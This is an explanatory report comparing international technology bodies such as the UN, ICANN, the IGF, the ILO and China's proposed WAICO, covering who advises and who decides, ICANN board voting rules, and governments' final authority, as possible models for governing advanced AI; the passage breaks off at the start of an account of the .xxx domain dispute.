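# Advisory and decision-making bodies in international technology governance, and their use as models for overseeing advanced AI

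## How international technology bodies divide advice from decision

International bodies for the internet, digital policy and artificial intelligence (AI) usually bring governments together with companies, engineers, scientists and civil society groups, but they differ in who advises and who decides. In the United Nations (UN), governments make the decisions and everyone else advises. At the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-governmental board makes the decisions, with advice from governments.

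The UN arrangement is the more common one. In December 2025, for example, ministers and heads of delegation met in New York to review twenty years of UN digital policy. Companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups had sent in their views beforehand. The governments welcomed these "inputs" in the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), but only the governments could vote on the text, which they adopted.

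ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's domain names. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), a board of directors exercises its powers, in most matters by a simple majority of the directors present. Work on policy is led by the "private sector", which ICANN defines broadly to include civil society, academics, engineers and ordinary users as well as businesses. Governments give advice through a Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and ICANN commits itself to "duly taking into account" that advice. But ICANN accepts in the same bylaws that governments are responsible for public policy, and says it has no regulatory authority from them. Its power comes from the contracts it can negotiate and enforce with registries (the companies that run top-level domains such as .org) and registrars (the companies that sell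 names within them).

Governments face the same choice over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including agents that act with little supervision. So far they have kept to the UN pattern. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can decide anything for a state. People who want a stronger body, or a less governmental one, tend to cite an existing institution as the model, so the exact powers of each institution matter.

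### Members, powers and tasks

A body's membership is separate from its powers. In an *intergovernmental* body, only states are voting members, though others may attend or speak. A *multi-stakeholder* body includes governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics, who may or may not have equal powers.

Other terms describe a body's powers and tasks. An *advisory body* produces output that the recipient may lawfully decline to follow. A *decision-making body* creates a rule, a budget or an obligation by its own vote or consensus. An *implementation body* carries out, follows up or reviews an existing agreement.

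A body's membership does not determine whether it can make decisions. The General Assembly is intergovernmental and makes decisions, at least about the UN's own budget and organs. ICANN is multi-stakeholder and also makes decisions, but the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a multi-stakeholder UN discussion forum open to all, cannot. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) consists of governments, but its advice does not bind ICANN's board. The board does need a 60% vote to reject the GAC's consensus advice, a threshold that dates back to ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016). The GAC also takes part in some decisions as one of five groups in ICANN's Empowered Community, which can reject budgets and remove directors.

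### What "final authority" can mean

Final authority is the legal power to accept, change or refuse a proposal after all the advice is in. People arguing about it often treat adopting a text, binding a state to it, and carrying it out as a single act, although different people can hold the power to do each.

Adopting a text can be quick. The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Panel's terms of reference without a vote on 26 August 2025, and this was enough to create the Panel because the Assembly can set up bodies within the UN on its own authority.

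The Assembly's decision did not bind any state. It only "encourages" states to support the Panel with voluntary contributions, so a state that gives nothing breaks no rule. States are usually bound through treaties that they ratify themselves. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers vote together on labour standards, the conference adopts a convention and each member state then decides whether to ratify it.

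The body that sets a policy may not control how it is carried out. In 2005 ICANN coordinated policy for the internet's root zone file, the master list that tells computers where to find each top-level domain, but the United States Department of Commerce had to authorise changes to the file itself. One government could therefore hold up a change to a system used worldwide, without having a vote on ICANN's board. The operators of the root servers, the machines that publish the file, had no formal relationship with any authority. The UN's *Report of the Working Group on Internet Governance* (WGIG, 2005) put the US government's role and the operators' lack of a formal relationship first among its priority issues.

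Much of the work of implementing international rules on advanced AI would fall to the companies that train and run the systems. An international body could therefore gain the power to adopt rules, and even to bind states to them, but still depend on national regulators and these companies for the rules to have any effect.

### Geneva, Tunis and "respective roles"

The present division of labour in UN digital policy dates from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. At Geneva, governments could not agree on who should govern the internet, but they agreed that its international management should be multilateral, transparent and democratic, with the full involvement of governments, companies, civil society and international organisations. BTW Media's *Geneva 2003 the compromise that deferred the authority question* notes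 that this formula lacked a final decision-maker, a voting rule, a path of appeal and an operating mandate. Governments that wanted an intergovernmental council could cite the word "multilateral", while defenders of ICANN could cite "full involvement".

In WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003), governments asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG). WGIG was to define internet governance, identify the relevant policy issues, develop a common understanding of each group's role, and report in time for the Tunis summit.

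The group had 40 members from governments, the private sector and civil society, who took part as equals and in their personal capacity. They included a deputy governor of Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator, the head of the Tunisian Internet Agency, the chairman of ICANN's committee for ordinary users and a coordinator from the Association for Progressive Communications. They met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005. Their chairman, Nitin Desai, called the group "an experiment that worked" in his preface to *Reforming Internet Governance*, a collection of essays by its members. One reason, according to an account published by Tudor Rose, is that the group was not negotiating a compromise, so its members could try to understand each other and set out a range of options. The success is limited evidence, however, because the group never had to settle who would hold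 power.

WGIG defined internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. It added that these roles would vary with the issue and sometimes overlap. Its lists of roles gave governments policymaking, oversight, legislation and treaties. They gave the private sector self-regulation, the drafting of policy proposals, and participation in national and international policy development. Civil society's roles included engaging in policy processes and helping to hold political and market forces to account.

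On oversight the group sent four models to Tunis, each dividing advice from decision in its own way:

- A Global Internet Council would take over the US government's functions and ICANN would answer to it. Governments would lead, companies and civil society would advise, and the GAC would disappear.
- No new oversight body would exist. The GAC might become stronger, and a new forum with full and equal participation could coordinate and make recommendations.
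- An International Internet Council would handle policy issues that touch national interests. Governments would again lead, with companies and civil society advising.
- Three bodies would share the work. Governments would lead a policy council, with companies and civil society as observers. The private sector would lead a reformed ICANN, which governments would advise and also oversee through a separate committee. A discussion forum would put everyone on an equal footing.

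Three of the four models gave governments the lead on public policy. The three-body model is the most useful for later designers because it gives the same governments different powers in each body. They would make decisions in the council, advise and supervise in ICANN, and only hold discussions in the forum.

The Tunis summit created none of the councils. A WSIS subcommittee under Ambassador Masood Khan of Pakistan was still working on the internet chapter from 13 to 15 November 2005, just before the summit opened. It held seven full sessions and began work on one section with proposals from nine delegations and regional groups. Governments adopted the working group's definition and its idea of a forum. They set up the IGF as a non-binding process with "no oversight function" (WSIS, *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society*, 2005). They addressed the dispute over oversight through "enhanced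 cooperation", a process to help governments carry out their public policy role on an equal footing while staying out of day-to-day technical operations.

Paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda sets out the "respective roles" of each group. Authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". Companies have an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society has one "especially at community level". Engineers and academics are recognized for contributing within those groups but have no role of their own.

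Readers can cite the definition to argue that all three groups develop and apply the rules together, or cite paragraph 35 to argue that the roles are unequal and that policy belongs to states. Governments have not chosen between these readings. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly repeated the definition, including the phrase "respective roles", in paragraph 88 of resolution A/RES/80/173 and reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts.

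### The UN's follow-up machinery

The Tunis summit also produced a long programme of work on connectivity, skills, security, media and other subjects. Governments decided that this work should not require new operational bodies and assigned it to the existing UN system. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) oversees the follow-up across the UN.

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body under ECOSOC, carries out the detailed review. It assesses progress and can review what governments have done, but it cannot compel them to act. Every two years it considers a report from the Secretary-General, and since the 2025 review the IGF must also report to it each year on improvements in how the forum works. The Commission can host working groups on disputed subjects. One dealt with enhanced cooperation, and another is now conducting a multi-stakeholder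 dialogue on data governance.

UN agencies coordinate through the UN Group on the Information Society. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, provides its secretariat, and the chair rotates every year. According to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, the 2025 resolution asked the group to write a joint road map for the Commission's 2026 session, connecting the WSIS programme with the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy and AI that UN member states adopted in 2024. ITU, as secretariat, was also to set up a task force on gaps in the financing of digital development, with results due in 2027. The group has to do all this within existing resources.

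The action-line facilitators work below that level. The Geneva plan divided the WSIS programme into eleven action lines, and the annex to the Tunis Agenda suggests one or more UN bodies to moderate each, such as ITU for infrastructure and security, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) for media, and the ILO and ITU together for electronic employment. Facilitators bring participants together and exchange information. The General Assembly has asked them for road maps with possible targets and indicators, also due in 2027.

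The newest part of the UN machinery is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helps coordinate digital work across the UN system and supports the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. The UN now has two partly overlapping programmes, one from WSIS and a newer one from the Compact, and the 2025 resolution repeatedly calls for coherence and for avoiding duplication. Much of the machinery's effort will go into making UN documents consistent with one another.

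All four are implementation bodies in the sense given above. They can report, coordinate and propose, but the General Assembly makes the larger decisions. It will review the Compact in 2027, when it may also decide whether to continue the terms of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. It plans to hold the next overall WSIS review in 2035.

### Six questions for describing any body

Labels such as "multi-stakeholder" hide a lot, and six plain questions bring most of it out.

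Members of these bodies may represent a state or an organisation, or they may serve as individuals. The UN Panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity, as WGIG's did, so none of them represents a government.

Governments can still influence advisory bodies through appointments. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer.

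Under line-by-line approval, governments must approve each sentence of an expert summary before publication. The UN General Assembly did not include this step in the UN Panel's terms, but it did require the annual report to be non-prescriptive, which means the report may present evidence relevant to policy but not recommend a policy.

Bodies differ in what the recipient must do with their advice. The recipient may have no obligation or may have to comply fully. A duty to respond falls between the two and requires the recipient to answer the advice, give reasons or open a procedure.

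A body that cannot demand information depends on what others choose to publish or hand over. The UN Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and its terms give it no right to demand other information.

A body can fail for lack of funding even if no one votes against its mandate. The UN Panel relies on secretariat support from existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The IGF became a permanent UN forum in 2025, and the General Assembly promised it "appropriate staffing and resources" under UN budget procedures. But in the same resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose how to fund the forum sustainably.

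The table applies the questions to four bodies. The ICANN entry covers the board, and the ILO entry covers the annual conference that adopts labour conventions.

| | IGF | ICANN | UN Panel | ILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits? | Anyone who wants to take part | Non-governmental directors | 40 individual experts | Governments, employers and workers |
| Who appoints them? | Nobody; participation is open | A nominating committee and ICANN's constituent groups | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments, in agreement with employers' and workers' organisations |
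| Who approves the text? | Nobody; there is no negotiated text | The board, usually by majority | The Panel | The conference, by a two-thirds vote |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing | Comply, if bound by contract | Nothing | Put the convention before national authorities; ratification is optional |
| What information can it demand? | None | What its contracts provide for | None | Reports from member states |
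| Who pays? | UN and voluntary donors | Domain-name companies, through fees | UN and voluntary donors | Member states |

The row on information is the most relevant to advanced AI, because developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems. The ILO can require reports from member states because they accepted that duty when they joined. ICANN can require disclosure in its contracts because registries and registrars need those contracts to do business. The UN Panel has no comparable way to require information from an AI developer or from the government of the country where the developer works.

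## The case for governments keeping the final say

A government can make an AI developer hand over information, which the UN Panel cannot do. It can pass a disclosure law, fine a company that ignores it, or keep the company's products off the market. Governments can also bind one another by treaty, and in many countries voters can remove them. People who want governments to keep final authority over technology policy argue mainly from these facts. They accept that companies, engineers and civil society groups have useful things to say, but they object to letting those groups decide, because the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them.

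### What governments can do that others cannot

An international rule on advanced AI would normally reach companies through national or regional law, such as the European Union's AI Act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, while the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Only the EU's institutions could make these decisions, though companies could lobby over them.

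The United States has similar power over the developers on its territory and has chosen to use little of it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. So a binding rule needs the consent of governments, as the legal argument shows, but governments may not make one.

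ICANN is a partial exception because it has authority through its contracts. But AI developers do not need a comparable contract with any international body, so an AI body modeled on ICANN would need another source of authority over them, most obviously a law.

The argument about representation is that a government is responsible for everyone in its territory, including people who have never heard of the forum where it is negotiating, while the participants in an open forum are those who know about it and have the time and money to attend. The UN General Assembly, citing ITU figures, put internet use at 94% of people in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. Open meetings on digital policy are likely to draw the least participation from places where the fewest people are online.

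The consultations before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, give some evidence that the choice of participants matters. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning helping countries develop their own skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A defender of state authority can argue that self-selected participants would have given poorer countries an agenda their governments did not want. But nobody asked people in those countries to rank these priorities themselves, and the groups that put safety first may have had better judgement on advanced AI.

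Companies also have far more money for this work than most civil society groups and many governments. Jones (2021) warned in *Digital governance must not marginalize smaller states* that the richest companies or the most powerful states could capture multi-stakeholder debates. Company leaders have since gained more access. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to the G7 summit in June 2026. ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting the following month. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

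Jones considered the participation of many groups, including companies, essential because it brings in expertise and makes the people affected more likely to accept a decision. But she thought governments should still have a key say as guardians of the public interest. This position is easier to defend than having governments decide alone, and it is close to what governments wrote at Tunis.

### "Enhanced cooperation" and the two working groups

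The case for governments keeping the final say usually rests on paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, which reserves authority over internet-related public policy to states. The paragraph does not require states to use that authority through the UN or any other shared body. The Tunis Agenda is a summit declaration, so it has political weight but does not bind states as a treaty would.

Paragraphs 68 to 71 cover how governments should use this authority together. Paragraph 68 gives all governments an equal role in international internet governance and asks them to consult other groups when they make policy. Paragraph 69 calls for enhanced cooperation. Governments that asked for an "equal footing" in 2005 had the US government's control over the root zone file in mind. Paragraph 70 says the cooperation should include globally applicable principles for managing critical internet resources. Paragraph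 71 asks the UN Secretary-General to start the process by early 2006, with all groups involved in their respective roles.

None of these paragraphs specifies a body to do the work, a voting rule, or a way to tell when governments have achieved enhanced cooperation. Two working groups under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development later tried to settle what the term required, one in 2013 and 2014 and the other from 2016 to 2018. Both included companies, engineers and civil society as well as governments.

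Neither group agreed on recommendations. Members disagreed about whether enhanced cooperation needed a new intergovernmental body. Some governments wanted one because no existing forum let them settle internet policy as equals. Other governments, along with most of the companies and engineers, thought existing organisations were already doing this work and feared that a new body would bring the network under political control. Both groups worked by consensus, so each side could block the other's proposal.

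In December 2025 the UN General Assembly recalled the second group's work but adopted none of its proposals. It asked the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments, with all other groups taking part. This may give governments a place to talk as equals, but the IGF cannot make decisions.

### The US vote against the UN Panel

The same disagreement over venue has now appeared in AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

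Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", she said in remarks carried by AP, arguing that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. She also objected that the selection process was not transparent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The final list included two Americans and two Chinese experts.

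The Panel can only publish evidence, so it could not take any legal authority from the United States. The US objection makes more sense as a worry about later rules. A report that most governments accept can set the agenda for those rules, and a government that expects to dislike them has reason to object early. Even so, US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel. Spain, which had helped broker the resolution creating it, argued that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways that no state can govern alone.

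The United States still takes part in some cooperation between governments, and a White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in July. But the country has put more effort into Pax Silica, a group it leads on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to the group's non-binding declaration after its June summit. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring growth in AI. Governments keep the final say in this format, and the United States has a large part in choosing which governments attend.

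At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the US representative again rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian trade press report *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the opposing position as an attempt by some major powers to keep their technological lead through monopoly. Both governments were defending their sovereignty, the United States against international bodies and China against US dominance of the technology.

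### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

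China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree.

It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may mix up the two.

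Public detail about how WAICO will make decisions is also scarce. The official summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary lists no organs, no voting rule and no role for companies or civil society. Those provisions would show whether WAICO can bind its members or only coordinate them.

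The functions reported so far for WAICO sound like coordination. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making AI systems compatible, and supporting open-source software. Shared standards can matter a good deal to companies that want to sell abroad. But none of these tasks requires the power to inspect a developer or stop a training run, so people should be careful about citing WAICO as a model of binding oversight.

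China presents WAICO as an addition to the UN. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) supports a central role for the UN and backs both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also says WAICO will be open to all countries. Guterres attended the signing. Even so, a new organisation with its own seat and members will compete with the UN for officials' time, especially from governments with few AI specialists.

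Some governments have joined both the American and the Chinese groups. Kazakhstan became a Pax Silica partner in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. A country that builds no frontier models may care more about getting chips from one group and training or open models from the other than about holding a consistent view on who should govern AI.

### One state, one vote

Many developing countries prefer the UN because each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, so a small state's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Small states can also pool their votes and speak through one delegation. In the February debate on the UN Panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and asked for international frameworks that guarantee these countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Guterres said in Shanghai, "Every nation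 needs a seat at the table", as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The number of forums is part of the problem. Jones described digital governance as a "glitter ball" of overlapping initiatives with no accessible centre. A large foreign ministry can send different specialists to ICANN, the standards bodies and the UN, while a small one may have a single official for all of them. UN procedure at least guarantees that official a turn to speak and a vote. Jones also found that voices from richer countries dominated bodies such as ICANN.

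Governments have accepted much of this criticism. In the 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the sovereign equality of states and recognised that a lack of money, technical limits and weak institutions keep many developing countries from participating fully in digital policymaking. Several participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Global Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the Dialogue's discussion abstract.

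States have equal votes in the Assembly, but some have far more influence over the technology than others. The UN Panel's first report estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A majority of the Assembly can therefore pass a text about advanced AI without the agreement of the governments best placed to carry it out.

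A vote in November 2026 came close to this situation. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and sent it to the full Assembly for December. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to CNews, Western governments objected especially to its passages on sharing technology. The sponsors also wanted to stop a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

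More governments withheld their support (99) than gave it. Compared with the 117 votes for the UN Panel, this suggests that most governments will back a shared source of evidence but are split over who should give technology to whom. Even if the full Assembly adopted the text, no one would be obliged to share a model or a chip. The one-state, one-vote rule gives developing countries real influence over UN declarations but much less over what developers do.

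### Whether governments know enough

Critics of government control point out that few officials understand advanced AI well, and that the technology changes faster than diplomats work. The UN Panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. The Global Dialogue's next session will come ten months after its first, so the systems under discussion may have changed substantially by then.

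Supporters of government control usually reply that a decision-maker can take expert advice without handing over the decision. Health ministers approve vaccines they could not have developed, and the UN Panel exists partly to give every government the same scientific starting point. Governments can also build their own expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and those it signed in May 2026 provide for evaluating models before release.

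This reply works better for some governments than for others. The US agreements depend on companies being willing to cooperate and having strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. Most governments have neither a testing institute nor that kind of leverage. The UN General Assembly has asked UN agencies to set up a fellowship on AI for government officials, which would help but would not give them access to unreleased models.

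Governments that have experts will not necessarily use them. The US order of June 2026 gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead on early access to models, and left the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the testing centre's parent body, with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new arrangement would connect with the centre's evaluations. A rule that gives governments the final say would need to specify which part of a government decides and whose tests it must consider before deciding.

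### Whether sovereignty protects governments from critics

Another objection is that some governments invoke sovereignty to avoid criticism. The claim that states answer to their whole populations is strongest where people can vote a government out and journalists can report on what it did. It is much weaker in Belarus, Cuba or Iran, all of which have signed the WAICO agreement. Giving such a state a seat may give no voice to the people it has silenced. Independent groups from these countries may be more likely to be heard in an open forum than through their national delegation.

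Supporters of state authority answer that governments can keep the vote and still let other groups take part. The Tunis text and the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution both pair the authority of states with the involvement of other groups. In the resolution, the General Assembly also calls on governments to refrain from internet shutdowns and to keep surveillance within human rights law. Supporters add that giving civil society a vote in an international body would not by itself help critics at home, since their government would still control the police, the courts and the local network.

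The second point is hard to dispute, but the first depends on procedure, because a government can endorse a paragraph against shutdowns and then order a shutdown without any penalty under the resolution. The safeguards with practical effect would be narrower: published drafts, a right for outside groups to attend and speak, and written reasons when governments reject what those groups say. States could grant all of these without giving up any votes.

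WAICO will be an early test of whether governments want to keep the final say. The principles in the chair's statement, as published by Jiemian, include respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations. The only outside contacts it describes for WAICO are with other international organisations.

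## The case for sharing decisions with non-governmental groups

The companies that run domain names know things about the network that a ministry cannot easily find out, such as which rule would break existing software or what a new check on customers would cost. They also have to carry out the rules. Supporters of sharing decisions with non-governmental groups therefore expect that if operators help write the rules, the rules will be better and operators will be more willing to follow them. They also want civil society groups and ordinary users involved, because users often notice harms before companies or governments do.

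The usual working example is ICANN, whose bylaws commit it to basing decisions on expert advice and to letting those most affected help develop policy.

ICANN's experience doesn't clearly show whether taking part in decisions makes operators more willing to comply. Registries and registrars follow its policies, but their contracts require them to. The root server operators are a better test, because ICANN's bylaws give it only the task of facilitating coordination among them. They all publish the same root zone file anyway, but each has a strong reason to, because a root server whose answers differed from the rest would cause faults for everyone who relied on it. Contracts and self-interest may therefore explain most of the compliance at ICANN, with participation adding a little.

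### Who chooses ICANN's board

Sixteen directors vote on the board under the bylaws as amended in November 2023. ICANN gave the same number in October 2025 in ICANN's *Tripti Sinha Reappointed Board Chair and Sajid Rahman Appointed Vice Chair*. They reach the board by several routes:

- A nominating committee picks eight.
- The Address Supporting Organization, which deals with internet addresses, picks two.
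- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for domains such as .br and .fr, picks two.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for domains such as .org, picks two.
- The At-Large Community, which represents individual users, picks one.
- ICANN's president holds the last seat by virtue of the job.

The Empowered Community formally appoints the first fifteen, but it has to appoint whomever these groups nominate.

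The nominating committee therefore matters most. It has eighteen voting delegates. Five come from the users' advisory committee and seven from the GNSO's constituent groups. Six other bodies send one each, including the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the GAC. (The bylaws are inconsistent on the GAC's delegate, who has a vote under Article 8 and none under Article 12.)

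Government officials cannot be directors. The ban covers anyone who holds elected office, or whose main job for a government or a treaty organisation is to develop or influence public policy. The GAC instead appoints one of the board's four non-voting liaisons, who can attend meetings, read board papers and speak.

ICANN's board must have at least one director from each of five world regions and no more than five from any one region, not counting the president. Directors must act as individuals in ICANN's interests, even against the wishes of the group that nominated them.

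### How a proposal becomes policy

Policy on generic domains starts in ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization, whose members include the registries and registrars that the policy will bind, as well as business users, trademark owners and non-commercial groups. When the board considers a proposal that would substantially affect the internet or third parties, ICANN must publish and explain it at least 21 days before the board acts. Anyone can comment and reply to others' comments. If the proposal raises public policy concerns, ICANN must also ask the Governmental Advisory Committee for its opinion.

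The board can then adopt the policy by a majority of all directors, or nine votes on a full board. Afterwards it must publish its reasons, how each director voted, and any statement a director wants to add. Few intergovernmental bodies publish this much about how individual members voted and why.

ICANN's remit is also narrow. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate website content or the services that use domain names, beyond its task of coordinating the names. The companies can accept majority decisions partly because the board decides on so few subjects.

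### How governments agree on advice

Any national government can join the GAC, and each member appoints one representative, who must be a public official. The committee sets out its positions in a communiqué at each ICANN meeting. Members start preparing it before they arrive, according to ICANN's *GAC Operational Updates and Meeting with the ASO* (2026). At the March 2026 meeting they had six drafting sessions. In the third, recorded in ICANN's *GAC Communique Drafting (3 of 6)* (2026), they still had to read text on the root server system and on ICANN's own reviews, with a proposal for consensus advice to come at the end.

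Consensus advice means advice that members adopt by general agreement "in the absence of any formal objection", so a single government can block it by objecting. ICANN wrote this definition into its bylaws, which means the GAC cannot switch to majority voting and still claim the extra protection that consensus advice receives.

If the board acts against GAC advice that falls short of consensus, it must still tell the GAC and give reasons. Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* describes these as two levels of duty.

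### What the board must do to refuse it

The board can reject consensus advice only if at least 60% of its members vote to do so. The board and the GAC must then try in good faith to find a solution that both accept. If they fail, the board can go ahead, but it must explain in its final decision why it did not follow the advice. Governments keep their powers at home, so a country that loses the argument at ICANN can still pass its own law.

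Sixty per cent of sixteen is 9.6, so a full board needs ten votes. But unless the bylaws refer to "all Directors", a vote of the board counts only those present at a meeting with a quorum, which is nine on a full board. The number of votes therefore depends on attendance:

| Directors present | Votes for an ordinary majority | Votes to reject GAC consensus advice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 9 |
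| 12 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 |

The 60% rule never adds more than one vote to the number required. It usually adds none for major policies, which already need nine votes from a full board, because 60% of fifteen directors is also nine. It adds a vote for these policies only when all sixteen directors attend. Directors who attend but abstain make rejection harder because they count towards the number present.

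People fought over this threshold as if it mattered more than it did. CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014) explains that the board could then decline GAC advice by a simple majority. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) sought comment on raising the threshold to two-thirds of all directors eligible to vote, or eleven of sixteen. CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) opposed the change, calling it a "governmental veto". The NCSG, which represents ICANN's non-commercial stakeholders, also objected in its comments, seeing no benefit in giving the GAC more power than ICANN's other committees.

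CCWG-Accountability, the working group that redesigned ICANN's accountability before US oversight ended, brought back the two-thirds figure in a version of its reform plan. The 60% in the final plan looks like a compromise.

The work of rejecting the advice deters the board more than the extra vote does. The board has to write reasons that governments will challenge in detail, then spend months negotiating with those governments. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that this burden can influence a decision before directors vote on rejecting the advice.

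### The end of US oversight

The US government gave up its authority over the root zone file on 1 October 2016. ICANN moved the work of maintaining the root zone's entries to PTI, a separate non-profit that it controls. A committee made up mainly of registry operators monitors PTI's performance, and a wider team reviews it at least every five years.

This left a gap, because the US government had been the only outside body with formal power over ICANN. Few people in ICANN wanted other governments to fill it. The bylaws barred the working group's later reforms from turning ICANN into a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. The Empowered Community took over part of the supervisory role instead. Its five members are the three supporting organisations, the users' advisory committee and the GAC.

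To reject a budget, someone must persuade one of these five groups to accept a petition within 21 days of the board's notice. That group then has seven days to get a second group's support. ICANN holds a public forum over the next 21 days, and the groups have another 21 days to decide. The budget is rejected if four groups support the petition and no more than one objects. The whole process takes about ten weeks.

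The community can also remove a single director or every director except the president, and it can go to court to enforce its rights. Three of the groups acting together can force an outside investigation into suspected fraud or gross mismanagement.

The GAC loses its vote when the community challenges a board decision that followed GAC consensus advice. It can still advise, and the number of groups needed to support the challenge falls from four to three. Without this rule, governments could press the board into a decision and then help to block a challenge to it.

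Most of these powers let the community stop something. It cannot use them to write policy or propose changes to the bylaws, but it must approve changes to the most important bylaws. In May 2026 the board approved amendments on how the community monitors and reviews PTI's work, and in July Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified that four groups had approved them. The GAC was not one of the four, although *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (Jeffrey, 2026) was also addressed to it. Under the bylaws, a group that does not reply counts as abstaining. Governments had a vote on this change to ICANN's constitution but did not use it to approve or stop the change.

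### The .xxx dispute

After ICANN invited proposals for "sponsored" domains in 2004, the company ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a domain for adult entertainment. A sponsored domain serves a defined community, and applicants must show that the community exists and supports the plan. According to TheDomains (2010), ICANN approved the application and then reopened it about a year and a half later.

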